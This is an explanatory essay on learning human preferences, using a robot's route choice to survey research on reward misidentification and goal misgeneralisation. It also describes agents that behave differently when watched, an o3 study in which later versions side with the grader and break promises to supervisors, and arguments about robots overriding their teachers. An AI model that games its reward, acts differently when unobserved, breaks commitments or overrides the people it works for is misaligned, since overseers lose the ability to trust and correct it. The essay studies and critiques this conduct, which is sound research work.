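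Caution can also hide a person's other preferences. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the move doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### Values or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

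A teacher who always sends the robot the long way may plan well and want it to be safe. The same behaviour fits a teacher who wants the robot to fall but plans as badly as possible, or one who has no preference and acts from habit. More observation can't rule out any of these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the teacher would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. Adding "and the person wants nothing" or "and the person wants to do exactly this" to a description of the behaviour makes it only slightly more complex. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so the explanation that the teacher wants a fall is about as simple as the explanation that the teacher wants safety. They argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is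 more complicated, because it has to specify which habits are biases and how strong those biases are.

One objection is that this last step is much weaker than the proofs. The odd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but the reasonable explanation might itself be the simplest, since a person's behaviour may come from goals and imperfect planning. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. The objection somewhat weakens the claim about complexity, but it does little to rule out the reversed pair. And separating the reward from the planner correctly matters more for a robot than for someone who only makes predictions, because the robot will pursue the reward with its own planner.

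Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope for the task. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. They describe as promising an early version of the work that Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) published as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In that work, a program starts with a model of a person as roughly rational, then adapts its model of their planning to fit systematic errors.

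The robot can dismiss the strangest explanations by assuming that its teacher doesn't want it to fall. But that assumption doesn't settle whether giving extra weight to certainty is a bias to correct or a preference to respect. Buchak and strict followers of expected utility theory disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that participants in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment on the Allais choices disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

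### Questions that separate the four teachers

A robot that can ask questions is better able to find out why its teacher is cautious than one that can only watch or show clips. Each question below distinguishes at least one reason for caution from the others.

| Question | Believes the chance of a fall is 8% | Counts a fall as −300 | Is risk-averse | Has a rule against going near the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
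| How often does the robot fall on the short route? | 8% | 3% | 3% | may have no estimate |
| Which is better, a certain fall or a certain trip of 170 steps? | the fall | the trip | the fall | the trip |
| What certain return is as good as taking the lift? | 10 | 10 | less than 10 | the rule gives no answer |
| Would you accept the short route if the chance of a fall were one in a billion? | yes | yes | yes | no |

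The question about the lift also helps show what kind of risk aversion the teacher has, but asking about several gambles with different probabilities would show this more reliably.

Real teachers may have more than one of these reasons, and what they say about a fall may not match what they choose when a fall is likely. Their answers are still more useful than another thousand clips, because the robot can respond to each reason differently. It can show the pessimist its records, correct its penalty to match the teacher who counts a fall as −300, and keep away from the drop for the teacher with the rule.

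The robot can also ask a risk-averse teacher whether they would still refuse the gamble after hearing the argument for judging it by its average outcome. If they would, their refusal is better evidence of a considered preference than one they would drop after the explanation, although their answer may depend on how the robot presents the argument.

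## Feedback in which safety cannot be told from other features

The teacher who counts a fall as −300 now compares whole routes instead of single trips, and the robot learns that this teacher rates the long route 3.48 points higher than the short one. But the long route differs from the short one both in taking more steps and in staying away from the drop. Features that always occur together in the feedback are confounded, so the learner can't tell which of them the teacher approved of.

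### Two missing routes

A route can be short or long, and dangerous or safe. The robot's training covers only two of the four combinations:

| | Short (4 steps) | Long (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the drop | in training, less preferred | not in training |
| Away from the drop | not in training | in training, preferred |

A simple reward gives each feature one weight:

score = w_long × long + w_safe × safe

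Here "long" is 1 for a ten-step route and 0 for a four-step one, and "safe" is 1 for a route away from the drop and 0 for one beside it. The long, safe route scores w_long + w_safe, and the short, dangerous one scores 0. Feedback on these two routes therefore fixes the sum of the two weights at 3.48 but doesn't determine the individual weights.

Each column below is a split that fits the feedback equally well, with w_long first and w_safe second:

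| Route | Length only (3.48, 0) | Equal split (1.74, 1.74) | Safety only (0, 3.48) | Teacher's own (−6, 9.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, beside the drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, away from the drop | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Short, away from the drop | 0 | 1.74 | 3.48 | 9.48 |
| Long, beside the drop | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0 | −6 |

The last column follows from the teacher's values. Six extra steps lose 6 points, and avoiding a 3% chance of a fall is worth 9.48 points.

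Now the owner builds a bridge that reaches the dock in four steps with no chance of a fall. A robot with either the length-only reward or the equal split stays on the long route and loses 6 points per trip. A program that starts both weights at zero learns the equal split, because every comparison changes both weights by the same amount. Under the safety-only reward, the bridge and the long route have equal value, so even a tiny penalty per step would make the robot take the bridge.

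The other missing route, a winding ten-step path along the edge, is more dangerous. If someone opens it, it gets the same length-only reward as the safe route, so the robot may take either.

Any comparison that includes either missing route separates the weights, so of the six possible pairs of the four routes, only the pair in the training data doesn't help. Comparing the bridge with the long, safe route isolates w_long, and comparing it with the short, dangerous route isolates w_safe. One answer can be enough to rule out the length-only reward, because the teacher picks the bridge over the long route almost every time, while the length-only reward predicts that choice only 3% of the time.

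Real routes have more than two features. If the long route also passes through the kitchen and has better lighting, the robot needs at least two more comparisons, each with a new combination of features. Someone has to think of these combinations, and trying the path along the edge would put the robot at risk.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had a program generate the examples. The paper illustrates the problem with a runaway train whose driver can switch tracks. Someone who wants the fewest people harmed and someone who refuses to harm one person to save others would make the same choice whenever one track is empty. They would disagree only in the rare case where switching would save several people and harm one.

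The program first learns from random behaviour how the environment works. It then makes up trips and asks the teacher to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It chooses trips on which several learned rewards disagree, trips that it rates very high or very low, and trips unlike any that the teacher has already marked. In a navigation task with simulated teachers, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Older methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A real teacher would have to make sense of the made-up trips, which is harder the less they resemble anything the teacher has seen.

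### When the danger never appears in training

A robot trained in a building with no drop gets no feedback about drops. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She wants it to be quick and to keep off the grass where possible. Her reward doesn't cover lava because there is none where she tests the robot, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava it meets later.

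Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces, and β sets how good a designer Alice is. No training route crosses lava, so this behaviour gets the same return whether the true reward makes lava terrible or wonderful. The robot can therefore learn about dirt and grass from Alice's reward, but it remains as uncertain about lava as before.

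That uncertainty has no effect if the robot averages over the possible rewards. Suppose that crossing three tiles of lava saves four steps, worth one point each, and that lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5 points per tile. The average is 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score. Crossing then scores 4 − 15 = −11 and the detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour.

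The test maps had lava on 5% of their tiles, while the training maps had none. Robots that planned for the worst case ran into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was still true when the robots had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings per tile. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

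The same method can handle confounded features. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but on some later tiles one sensor's reading matched the target and the other's matched grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Of the four routes, the long, safe one scores 3.48 under every split of the weights. The bridge scores 0 under the length-only reward, and the winding path along the edge scores −6 under the teacher's own reward. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore always takes the long, safe route. It stays away from the edge but never uses the bridge, so it gives up 6 points a trip for as long as it remains uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

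Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it measures every route against the bridge, the bridge scores zero under all the rewards, and the robot will choose it unless another route scores higher under every one of them. In this example the robot would take the bridge, although nothing about the teacher has changed. In their tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

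This caution comes from not knowing the reward, so a robot certain that a fall counts as −100 would still take the short route.

Asking the teacher about the bridge can remove the uncertainty that makes the robot avoid it, and in the building a single question could end the unnecessary detours. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions about places the robot meets in use. Once the robot has collected a batch of these places, a person says which of several possible rewards would produce the best behaviour in each one. The program chooses the questions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, uses the answers to update the probability of each reward, and carries those probabilities over to the next batch. While it is still uncertain, the robot either plans for the worst case or subtracts a penalty for uncertain rewards. In Liampas's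 grid experiments, this method was more accurate and efficient than earlier versions and adapted quickly to new kinds of terrain.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict a teacher's choices almost perfectly and still be based on the wrong feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave a program 52,326 comparisons from a simulated teacher on each of three robot-arm tasks. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one:

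| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching the patient's mouth from the front. The program learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. In the clips, this was almost the same as rewarding closeness to the mouth, but the trained agent moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

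In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the clips, faster movement came with slightly higher reward, so the program gave speed a small positive weight. That weight had little effect at ordinary speeds but a large one once the arm spun far faster than in any clip. On all three tasks, the failing agents scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones, so they had done what they were trained to do.

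Leaving out irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's speed, helped a lot in the reaching task. But when the reward program lacked a relevant input, the food, the agent spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any input about the food, so the missing input had damaged the learned reward and not the agent's control of the arm. Similarly, a reward program with no input for the drop may have only the route's length to explain the teacher's approval.

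Checking the learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal these failures. When the teacher made some kinds of error, the learned reward was at least as accurate as one learned from a perfect teacher, but agents trained on it performed much worse. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the behaviour in the clips, but this made performance worse because the penalty gave the agent another way to raise its score without doing the task.

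Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. The proxy correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour but stops doing so once an agent optimises it. High accuracy on ordinary trips therefore does not protect against reward hacking, since a proxy has to do fairly well there to count as one. The robot's results fit this definition, because length and safety correlate perfectly on its training routes but stop correlating as soon as it adds length by wandering along the edge.

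### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also pick up the wrong feature even when its reward is correct. In what became a standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal.

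*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to settle on a wrong feature when it is easier to detect than the right one or gives more frequent signals. The robot could settle on route length instead of safety in this way, because it can count every step but falls on only three of every hundred short trips.

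The learner's own tendencies may also determine which feature it pursues when the feedback fits more than one. In one maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape, and a teacher who cared about shape would have given the same feedback.

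Varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent could later find it anywhere. But in a maze where the target was always near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area where the target could appear was quite large. These training sets were also enormous. The 2023 repetition used 100,000 levels, and 2% of them is 2,000. A teacher would not compare that many bridges. A person who gives a few dozen answers has to choose the unusual cases deliberately.

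*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) links the two kinds of failure, noting that confusion in a learned reward can also lead an agent to optimise the wrong goal. The two failures need different checks, however. A designer can sometimes find a bad learned reward by inspecting it, but in CoinRun the reward was correct, and the problem became visible only when the coin was moved.

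### When approval depends on being watched

Danger can also be confounded with the teacher's presence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a small grid for studying this. A short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer one goes around it. A supervisor is present in half of the attempts, and the agent can tell when. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile, but only if the supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long path in both cases.

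*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the totals:

| | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent receives for the short path | 17 | 47 |
| What the short path is really worth to the designers | 17 | 17 |
| Long path, by either measure | 41 | 41 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives takes the long path when the supervisor is there and the short one otherwise. Its average reward is 44, compared with 41 for an agent that always takes the long path, but it averages only 29 by the designers' measure. A supervisor who judged it only on the runs they watched would find no fault with it.

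The agent can do this only because it knows when it is being watched. If it couldn't tell, the short path would average 32, less than the long path's 41. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections. If each trip has probability p of being inspected and the agent can't predict the inspections, the short path earns 47 − 30p on average, which is less than 41 when p is above 0.2. With a penalty of 60 instead of 30, p would only need to be above 0.1.

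The problem can also lie in how the program interprets a lack of feedback. An unwatched step brings no punishment, and ordinary reinforcement learning counts that as a reward of zero. *Parenting* (2019) treats it as missing feedback instead. The agent learned by asking 50 questions of a supervisor who was always present, then worked on the same grid without one. It kept to the best policy in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four, presumably because the unwatched grid looked different to it. This approach relies on the agent applying what it learned to a setting it has never seen, which failed in CoinRun.

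More recently, researchers have tested language-model agents on the grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines whether such an agent behaves the same with and without supervision. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes the layout and the moves to its agents but never mentions a safety goal, so they must learn from experience what is dangerous. It also recreates the same dangers in office tasks, including a database migration and a compliance review.

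### What the user wants and what the grader rewards

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, with a program called a grader that scores each answer. Usually the grader rewards what users and developers want. A model that does what users want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards then behave identically, just as the rewards for length and for safety agree on the two training routes. Telling the model that the grader rewards something else may not reveal which kind it is, because it may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

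Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to create the missing cases. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then set both copies the same programming tasks and calculated a gap for each style:

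gap = (how often the model uses style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (how often it uses A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties. In early trials where they described only one party, models assumed that the other wanted the same thing, so the results didn't show which party the models were serving.

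To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps pointed to the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning.

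They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed little. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions or authority in general.

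Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand that the task be finished.

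| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said that the leaders preferred a finished task. It could look very honest in a test whose grader valued honesty, which would be poor evidence of what it would do under another grader.

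The method also picked out models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original version of one model to 86 for the cheating version. For another model, it rose from 2 to 15.

The o3 finding comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. That objection is weaker against the rise within the o3 run, and the researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning explained the rise.

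### Knowing a preference and acting on it

The late version of o3 had documents that covered the leaders' preference as fully as the grader's, so it didn't break its promise for lack of information about the leaders. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the model recalls that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader will run the tests and fail an honest answer, it makes the promise and breaks it.

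*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a model often took an action even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people.

An agent represents a preference if it can predict what the teacher would choose. It acts on the preference if its own choices change when the teacher's preference does. A robot might correctly answer that its teacher prefers the long route, but use this knowledge only to predict when the teacher will say "good". On the grid with the yellow tile, such an agent could state on every attempt that the supervisor objects to the short path, and still take that path on the half of attempts that nobody watches.

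An agent that answers correctly may also consider less while it works than its answer suggests. The question draws attention to the teacher's preference, which the agent may not consider when it is looking for the dock. A reminder at the right moment might then help, but it would do little for an agent that considers the preference and follows the reward anyway.

The bridge is therefore a good test of what the robot has learned about its teacher, but not of whether it follows the teacher's preference or the reward. If the robot is rewarded for every choice the teacher approves of, both give it a good reason to cross. Telling these reasons apart requires a case where the reward and the teacher's preference conflict. For instance, someone could tell the robot that the automated score favours the short route on a day when the teacher still wants the long one, then reverse the two on another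 day. The robot's answers to questions could be the same on both days, so the evidence has to come from the route it takes.

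## The case for taking the highest-value route

When the robot takes the short route against its teacher's wishes, it gains 2.52 points a trip on average. The case for letting it do so has four premises:

1. The agent and the teacher have the same goal.
2. The reward includes everything the teacher cares about.
3. The agent's estimates of the danger are at least as good as the teacher's.
4. Overriding the teacher's preference loses nothing else of value.

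If all four claims are true, the long route only wastes steps. But of the four cautious teachers, only the pessimist, who overestimates the chance of a fall, clearly fits the argument. The other three reject the claim about the reward, because the robot's reward sets too small a penalty for a fall, doesn't account for an aversion to risk, or leaves out a rule.

### Same goal, different losses

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a good reason to think that an agent shares its teacher's goal. Employers need incentive schemes because employees have desires of their own. A program has none, and a designer who knew the correct reward could program it in, so any mismatch comes from missing information about the reward.

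An agent can have the correct reward for every outcome and still favour different risks from the person it works for. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. An agent stops when its budget reaches zero, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond what it has left, while the person bears the whole loss.

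One of their examples is an AI assistant whose user has limited patience. With one round to go and 10 points of patience left, the assistant can give three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

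The assistant gives the very detailed answer because it loses only 10 for either kind of failure. Similarly, if the robot could lose no more than 20 points from a fall, it would take the short route whenever the chance of a fall was below one in six. Its teacher, who loses the full 100, would take that route only if the chance were below 5.2%.

Raising the penalty for a fall to −1,000 would change nothing, because the robot would still count only 20. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to add reward to outcomes that only the safer action can produce, such as a slow arrival. This may not work where the safe and risky actions share outcomes.

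They also tried a small, informal test on five language models. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. Silver pays more on average, but a player who can't lose more than they have should start with gold, which leads to an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Three reasoning models chose gold when they had time to think and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. Over ten rounds, where going broke early costs more, all five chose silver.

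A defender of the argument can reply that a reward is incorrect if it ignores losses after the agent stops. That seems right, and the designer can fix the reward by making the agent count those losses. But the designer has to notice the problem, and the teacher's objection to the short route may be the first sign of it.

### When a preference is evidence about the reward

A complete reward looks achievable for a narrow task like the robot's trips, because the designer can assign a number to each step, arrival and fall. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that expecting a complete reward is usually too optimistic, because rewards have gaps for the same reasons that contracts do. One reason is that providing for every case takes too much effort or is impossible.

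The gaps can be large in self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how often a car could crash before each of several published rewards would favour leaving it parked. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that common rewards penalise collisions but score a near miss the same as safer driving. When *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a term for risk, the collision rate in dense simulated traffic fell from about 62% to 38.8%.

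A passenger who disliked the near misses would have been right that the reward left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that when resources are limited and the reward omits some of what a person values, an agent that keeps optimising can, under certain further conditions, make the person's overall result arbitrarily bad.

The robot can therefore treat its teacher's preference as evidence. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to a fall counting as −100 and a 20% probability to −300. If −100 is right, the teacher asks for the long route by mistake 10% of the time. If −300 is right, the teacher asks for it 90% of the time. After one such request, the probability of −300 rises to 69%. The average penalty is then about −238, which makes the short route worth 8.4, so the robot chooses the long route because it now estimates that route's value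 to be higher.

If a teacher would ask for the longer, safer route no matter how bad a fall would be, the request is not evidence of how bad a fall is, and the robot should not change its value estimates. The more reliably the teacher's orders reflect what the teacher values, the more the robot should revise its estimates in response to them.

### Should robots be obedient?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides what to do. Both aim for the same reward, a weighted sum of features of the action, but only the person knows the weights. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes slips:

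P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Q(s, a) is the action's value under the person's true weights. As β approaches zero, the person always orders the best action, and as β grows, the orders become random. Most of the analysis treats choices as independent, so no action affects what comes later.

A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn more than it would by following orders.

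Suppose a teacher really counts a fall as −100 and knows that the chance of one is 3%. With β = 2, this teacher orders the long route by mistake on about 22% of trips, so an obedient robot loses an average of 0.56 points a trip. A robot that has seen many orders can work out that the teacher values the short route more highly, and then take it every time. With β = 10, the obedient robot loses 1.10 points a trip. Learning the teacher's values therefore helps the robot more when the teacher is more careless, but it also takes more orders.

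Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the robot's model of the person is right. The best robot acts on the average of the weights it considers possible, given the orders so far. It never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and the two behave identically only if the person never errs. In the long run, the robot avoids all the losses that the person's mistakes would have caused, and it obeys only when the order is the best one.

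This argument is a good reason to ignore an occasional slip, but a weak reason to override a settled preference. With β = 2, the teacher in the example would choose the long route in all five of five orders only about once in 1,900 such sets. A robot that received five such orders should treat them as evidence that a fall is worse than −100.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

The result can reverse if the robot's model lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose people walk below the drop during 30% of trips, and a fall then counts as −300. The teacher never makes a mistake, and orders the long route on exactly those trips. A robot that doesn't represent the people below sees that 70% of orders favour the short route and treats the rest as mistakes. It therefore takes the short route every time and averages 10.72 a trip, while a robot that obeyed every order would average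 11.76.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

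The method of estimating the weights also matters. A robot can use the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Its actions then stay the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, whereas the theoretically best robot's actions may change. A robot using this method also obeys the first order if any robot that infers preferences would.

A robot can detect that its model is missing a feature when the teacher's orders don't fit any weighting of the features it has. Suppose its model counts only steps, and the teacher orders a seven-step route because it is well lit. If steps are bad, the shortest route, at four steps, is best. If steps are good, the longest, at ten, is best. No weight on steps makes the seven-step route the best choice, so the order doesn't fit the model. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and check whether, given each order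 alone, it would have chosen the same action. If too many orders failed this check, the robot kept obeying. It did better than the standard robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable. The check can fail, though. In the example with people below the drop, the robot could explain each order on its own, but it wrongly treated the variation between orders as noise.

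Later work on robot arms addresses this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that being unsure which hypothesis is right doesn't help a robot when all of them are wrong, so the robot should also check how well any of them explains what the person did. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which used an earlier version of the method, robots learned less from corrections they couldn't explain. This significantly reduced unintended learning, but the robots could not identify which feature was missing.

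Language models have reduced the problem of machines not knowing what people commonly care about. Dragan, one of Milli's co-authors, once worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards, not realising that anyone cared about it. By 2024, a language model could correctly say whether someone would mind. Dragan worried instead that developers have no reliable way to make such knowledge part of what the model optimises.

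Other researchers have studied when an assistant should refuse an order. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the assistant as a guide dog that can see hazards its handler can't. The dog's best strategy is to obey every order except a harmful one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that an assistant should work out the person's plan before deciding how to respond to a conflict. But a guide dog disobeys to keep its handler out of traffic, so its example does little to justify a robot that walks along an edge after being told to take a safer route.

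### Who estimates the danger better

On some kinds of prediction, AI systems are now about as good as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. That is statistically a tie, and the gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional records, on its test ForecastBench. A bot led the summer Metaculus Cup in late August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.)

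In these contests, though, forecasters predict events in the wider world, on questions someone else chose. An agent that judges its own plans has to predict its own success, and it tends to pick the plan it has overestimated most (the optimiser's curse again).

Agents have been poor at judging their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each judge finished attempts at 100 programming tasks by agents built on that same model. One model's estimates of the chance of success averaged 77%, but only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. Across all the tests, the models gave high estimates for about 62% of the failures and low estimates for only 11% of the successes. Telling them to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

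Newer models than these are available, but *Blind Spots* (October 2026) still found that every model it tested overestimated its success before starting a task, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. Making progress on a task doesn't reliably correct this overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, the agent was on average 77% confident of success, but it completed only 31% of them.

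An agent that reasons well from overconfident estimates can still make poor decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the models made poor decisions. Some learned from failure to turn down more jobs, but all remained somewhat overconfident.

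If the robot puts its chance of crossing safely by the short route at 97%, an overestimate of 2.2 points is enough to make the long route better. If the estimate is 13 points too high, the short route is worth −2.56. Crossing a floor is much easier than programming tasks, so the robot's errors may well be smaller.

The robot can also count its falls instead of relying on its own judgement of its ability. If it measured a fall rate of 3%, it would need about 250 trips, with seven or eight falls, for that rate to be two standard errors below the break-even point. With that record, from trips under the same conditions, its estimate probably deserves more trust than the pessimist's, but without such a record its confidence is weak evidence.

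### What an override costs the teacher

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that does simple sums itself although its instructions require it to use a calculator. If the answer is right, the agent has saved time and the designer may not mind, but the designer no longer knows which other instructions the agent treats as optional.

A teacher who expects the robot to take the long route may let people work below the drop. If the robot then overrides the teacher and takes the short route, the override makes that route worse than the long one, because a fall counts as −300 and the short route is worth only 6.52.

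Overrides also make faults harder to spot. Suppose one robot in a hundred is faulty and always walks along the edge. If the working robots always obey, any robot on the edge is faulty. If they override their orders on one trip in ten, about 91% of the robots a teacher sees on the edge are working properly, so the teacher will soon stop checking.

Some evidence suggests that people work better with a system they can predict. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game study in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One failure occurred only when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of soldiers, so people who understood it could lure enemies elsewhere. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) shows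 that the most accurate model can lower a team's performance. But direct evidence is limited, and *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) notes that few experiments have measured how an agent's predictability affects a team.

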